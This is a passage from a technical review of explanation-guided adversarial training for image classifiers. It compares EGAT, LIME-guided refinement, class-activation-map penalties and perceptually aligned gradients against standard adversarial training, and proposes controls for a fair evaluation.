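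However, the main comparison did not include standard PGD training or TRADES. One of the compared methods uses a form of adversarial training, but it is designed to handle shifts between data sources, and it did worse under attack than ordinary training on six of the eight datasets. The ablation is therefore more informative than the main comparison. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | EGAT without the alignment loss | Full EGAT |
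|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 62.4% | 55.3% |
| Mean | 13.1% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

Without alignment to the mask, accuracy was higher on five datasets, equal on one and lower on two. More than half of the difference in the means comes from Location 100, and without it the gap shrinks to 0.9 points. The camera-trap test sets average only about 550 images, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about two points. The alignment loss probably has little effect on robust accuracy.

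An explanation may improve clean accuracy at the expense of robust accuracy. On the seven datasets other than Caltech101, adding the alignment loss raised average accuracy on clean images from 82.4% to 83.7% and lowered accuracy under attack from 52.5% to 50.5%. Giving the adversarial loss a slightly smaller weight might have had the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also removed the whole adversarial loss but kept the alignment loss and the regulariser. On the same seven datasets, accuracy under attack averaged 17.4%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training and 50.5% for full EGAT. Most of the gain therefore depends on the adversarial loss.

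The version of EGAT without alignment still penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map under attack, so this result does not show that explanations are useless there. Changing only that penalty's weight, from 0.2 to zero, would isolate its effect. The 2019 work on Integrated Gradients gives some reason to doubt that the penalty matters much, since stabilising those maps lowered accuracy under attack on three of four datasets.

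#### Are the explanations better?

A defender might accept slightly lower robustness in return for a more trustworthy explanation. Chen and colleagues measure trustworthiness by intervening on the image. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the network's confidence after they remove the highest-scoring pixels, so a high value suggests that the prediction depended on those pixels. Sufficiency is the fall after they keep only those pixels, so a low value is better.

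Some of the gains from alignment are large. Comprehensiveness rose from 37.7 to 58.4 at Location 46, and the sufficiency score on Caltech101 improved from 23.7 to 1.4. But full EGAT had better comprehensiveness on only four of the eight datasets and better sufficiency on only two. Chen and colleagues recommend the full version for uses such as medical imaging, where people need to check the explanation, and consider the simpler version reasonable elsewhere. The mixed scores make even the recommendation for the full version uncertain.

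A better mask might change the result. When the group replaced the greyscale copies with hand-drawn masks, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale masks lowered accuracy. These figures are for clean images, so they show that good masks help a network cope with new kinds of photograph. The group did not report accuracy under attack with the hand-drawn masks, which would have been a much fairer test of explanation guidance.

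### LIME-guided refinement

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find the pixels that a network should stop relying on. Their method starts with an ordinary trained network and repeats a cycle:

1. Run LIME on the training images.
2. Flag a pixel as spurious if it has a high LIME score without support from a reference network, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME score varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image.
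3. Set the flagged pixels to zero in the training images.
4. Retrain the network with a penalty on the gradient at those pixels, and with FGSM attacks.

A ResNet-50 is used as the reference for which features are relevant to the class. This is a weak standard, since ReX's comparison of 15 networks found that different designs often rely on different parts of the same picture.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 21.95% to 50.05% under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, just below 8/255, and from 44.06% to 71.41% under PGD with a budget of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 11.38% to 24.62% under the same FGSM attack and from 23.06% to 41.96% under the same PGD attack.

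The baseline appears to have had no adversarial training. The published algorithm begins with "standard training" and adds adversarial training only during refinement. An earlier account of the method, *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (Nayyem, Rakin and Wang, 2024), also describes a baseline trained on the training set and lists adversarial training among the later steps. The gain therefore combines the effects of masking, the gradient penalty and FGSM training. Wang and colleagues mention ablation studies in their conclusion but give no results from them.

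FGSM training could plausibly account for most of the improvement. Mądry's group had already reached 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 in 2017 using adversarial training without explanations, though their network was larger. Wang's group did not test the refined network with AutoAttack or an attack designed for their method, so its robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget could be well below 50%.

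Their results on corrupted images are hard to reconcile with the others. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, the refined network averaged 82.45% on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects but only 50.05% on ordinary pictures, even though corruption should make classification harder. Perhaps the group trained separate networks on the corrupted images, in which case the two figures come from different classifiers.

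#### A gap in the bound

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the size of a successful attack. For a budget that limits each pixel value separately, it is

$$\frac{\ell(x)}{\sum_{i\in U}\left|\partial f_y/\partial x_i\right|} ,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the correct class's smallest lead over any rival and $f_y$ is its score. The sum covers only $U$, the pixel values that LIME did not flag.

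The derivation assumes that training has made the gradients at the flagged pixels small, and then treats them as zero. Small gradients at many pixels can add up, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in the first place. Suppose that the correct class leads by 1.0 and that only its own score, which is linear, depends on the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If 100 are unflagged with gradients of 0.1 and the other 2,972 are flagged with gradients of 0.01, the bound and the true limit are

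$$\frac{1}{100\times 0.1} = 0.1, \qquad \frac{1}{100\times 0.1 + 2{,}972\times 0.01} \approx 0.025 .$$

The bound implies that the classifier is safe against perturbations of up to about 26/255, but an attacker needs only about 6/255. Including the flagged gradients in the denominator would fix this part of the argument. The bound would still be approximate for a real network, because it uses the gradient at a single point and ignores changes in the rival class's score.

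### Stable maps without an adversarial loss

Training on explanations without the usual adversarial loss offers another way to separate the two. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, did this with class activation maps. In the networks they used, the values in a class's map add up to that class's score. They compared the maps of the clean and attacked images for both the correct class $y$ and the attacker's class $t$, and proved that any successful attack must satisfy

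$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,t)-I(x',t)\|_1\Big) \ge \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big),$$

where $I(x,c)$ is the map for class $c$.

For example, if the two scores are 5 and 2, an attack has to close a gap of 3. Each score is the sum of a map, so the two maps must change by at least 3 in total. Boopathy and colleagues argue that earlier attacks could keep a map looking normal because researchers checked the map for only one class. Measuring how much the maps change requires the clean image, so the method suits training better than inspecting incoming pictures.

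Their training loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus a penalty on how much the maps change when the image is perturbed. One version, Int, searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. The other, Int2, uses the perturbation that PGD finds for the classification loss. Both therefore train on worst-case perturbations, although neither penalizes the network for mislabeling attacked images.

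The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200-step PGD, for a slim version of a Wide ResNet.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Adversarial training and Int | 66.5% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial training and Int2 | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% |

The last two rows are the most direct test of this question because they add a map penalty to adversarial training. The gain at 8/255 is 15 to 16.5 points, far more than any map-guided method has achieved over a well-trained baseline. Int scored only 6.5% with the map for the correct class alone, so the choice of maps matters.

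The baseline looks weak, though. Every method raised the perturbation budget gradually during training and reached 8/255 only at the end, so adversarial training included few full-strength attacks. Adversarial training scored 17.0% on the Wide ResNet but 28.5% on a simple network with three convolutional layers, where it beat Int's 21.5%. The test also used only 200 images. Boopathy and colleagues checked that accuracy fell with more PGD steps and larger budgets, which rules out some forms of gradient masking, but did not run AutoAttack.

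Even if the gain is real, the map may not be the cause. Since the map's values add up to the class score, a penalty on changes in the map also limits changes in the score, much as TRADES limits changes in the output. The map also constrains where the changes occur, so increases in one region can't cancel decreases in another. A useful control would penalise changes in the class scores with the same weight and no map.

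### Aligned gradients without attacks

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, went further and trained without any attacked images. Their starting point was the clearer gradients of adversarially trained networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, had found the same in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. Ganz and colleagues asked whether it also works the other way round. They trained on

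$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big),$$

where $g(x,c)$ is a target direction that should make the image look more like class $c$. The second term controls the direction of each gradient and ignores its length, unlike the gradient penalties described earlier.

They tried four sources for the targets. Three give targets that point from the current image towards an example of the class: an arbitrary training picture, the average picture, or the most similar picture from a limited sample. The fourth uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and takes the difference between the changes it computes with and without the class label. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation is at most 0.5.

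| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One arbitrary picture per class | 79.5% | 13.5% | 46.6% |
| Average picture | 81.4% | 11.2% | 47.3% |
| Most similar picture | 80.7% | 7.5% | 42.1% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 24.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 82.5% | 37.6% | 56.6% |

This is good evidence that shaping gradients can produce robustness without attacks, because AutoAttack is a demanding test. But adversarial training still did much better at the usual budget, even though its score of 37.6% was lower than the 43% to 49.5% that other groups got with the same design.

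The aligned network did better where training data were scarce. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 43.5%, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. A hospital with few scans might be in the same position, but the method also needs a diffusion model trained on similar images. Given such a model, training was about twice as fast as seven-step PGD training.

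It is unclear whether the targets count as explanations, because they prescribe what a network should use rather than describe what it does use. The arbitrary picture is the closest of them to a random map, and it worked better at 8/255 than the average or the most similar picture. A possible reason is that when the target is $r_c - x$ for a fixed picture $r_c$, the targets for classes $y$ and $t$ differ by $r_y - r_t$, which is the same for every image. Training would then push the network towards a simple, nearly linear rule and away from the fine patterns that attackers exploit. The diffusion targets did better still, so the content of the targets evidently matters too.

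Ganz and colleagues also added their loss to adversarial training and kept the other settings fixed, a comparison that EGAT and LIME-guided refinement lack. Under the kind of attack used in training, accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% for a ResNet-18 with PGD training, and from 43.54% to 45.78% for a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES. The gains were larger, at 3.89 and 5.25 points, when perturbations were measured differently in testing than in training. This suggests that guidance may help protect against unfamiliar attacks. But the TRADES baseline is about nine points below the 52.46% that the same architecture reached in the CausalAdv experiments, and the gain might shrink with a stronger baseline.

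### Controls for a fair test

A fair test would train the same network on the same images with the same PGD attacks, and change only the extra term. Comparing five versions would separate the possible sources of any gain.

| Version | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with equal total computation | Whether the method is worth its cost |
| The extra loss with no map, applied evenly to the whole image | Whether the loss helps by itself |
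| The extra loss with a random map of equal area | Whether concentrating on any region helps |
| The extra loss with an ordinary attribution map | Whether the location of the region matters |
| The extra loss with a causal map | Whether finding the region by intervention improves on using gradients |

Causal maps take a lot of computation to produce, so the first version should get an equal amount for longer training, a larger network or more synthetic images. Researchers should also put the same effort into choosing each version's settings and when to stop training, since those choices have shifted baselines by several points.

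For the random maps, giving each image another image's map is better than scattering pixels, because it preserves the typical size and shape of a compact region. If these borrowed maps work as well as the right ones, the method doesn't depend on explaining individual decisions. Luo and colleagues came close to this test when they gave every image in HICAT the same weight, but they did not try borrowed masks. Their best results came from object outlines, so a sixth version with outlines would show whether a causal map is any better than knowing where the object is.

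Researchers should try the causal version with both a map of the clean decision and a map of the attack. To keep compute low, they could start with a small network, recompute the attack maps every few passes through the data, and measure how quickly the old maps go out of date.

The attacks have to be strong enough to expose a false gain. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the main requirements from an earlier checklist: adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has run for long enough. AutoAttack provides the varied set and helps with the check, but evaluators still have to design an adaptive attack for the particular method.

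The test set must also be large enough to detect a small gain. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of the test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 points with 10,000 images and 2.2 points with 200. A one-point gain would therefore be detectable with 10,000 images but not with 200. Training each version several times from different random starting points would show whether the gain is larger than the variation between runs.
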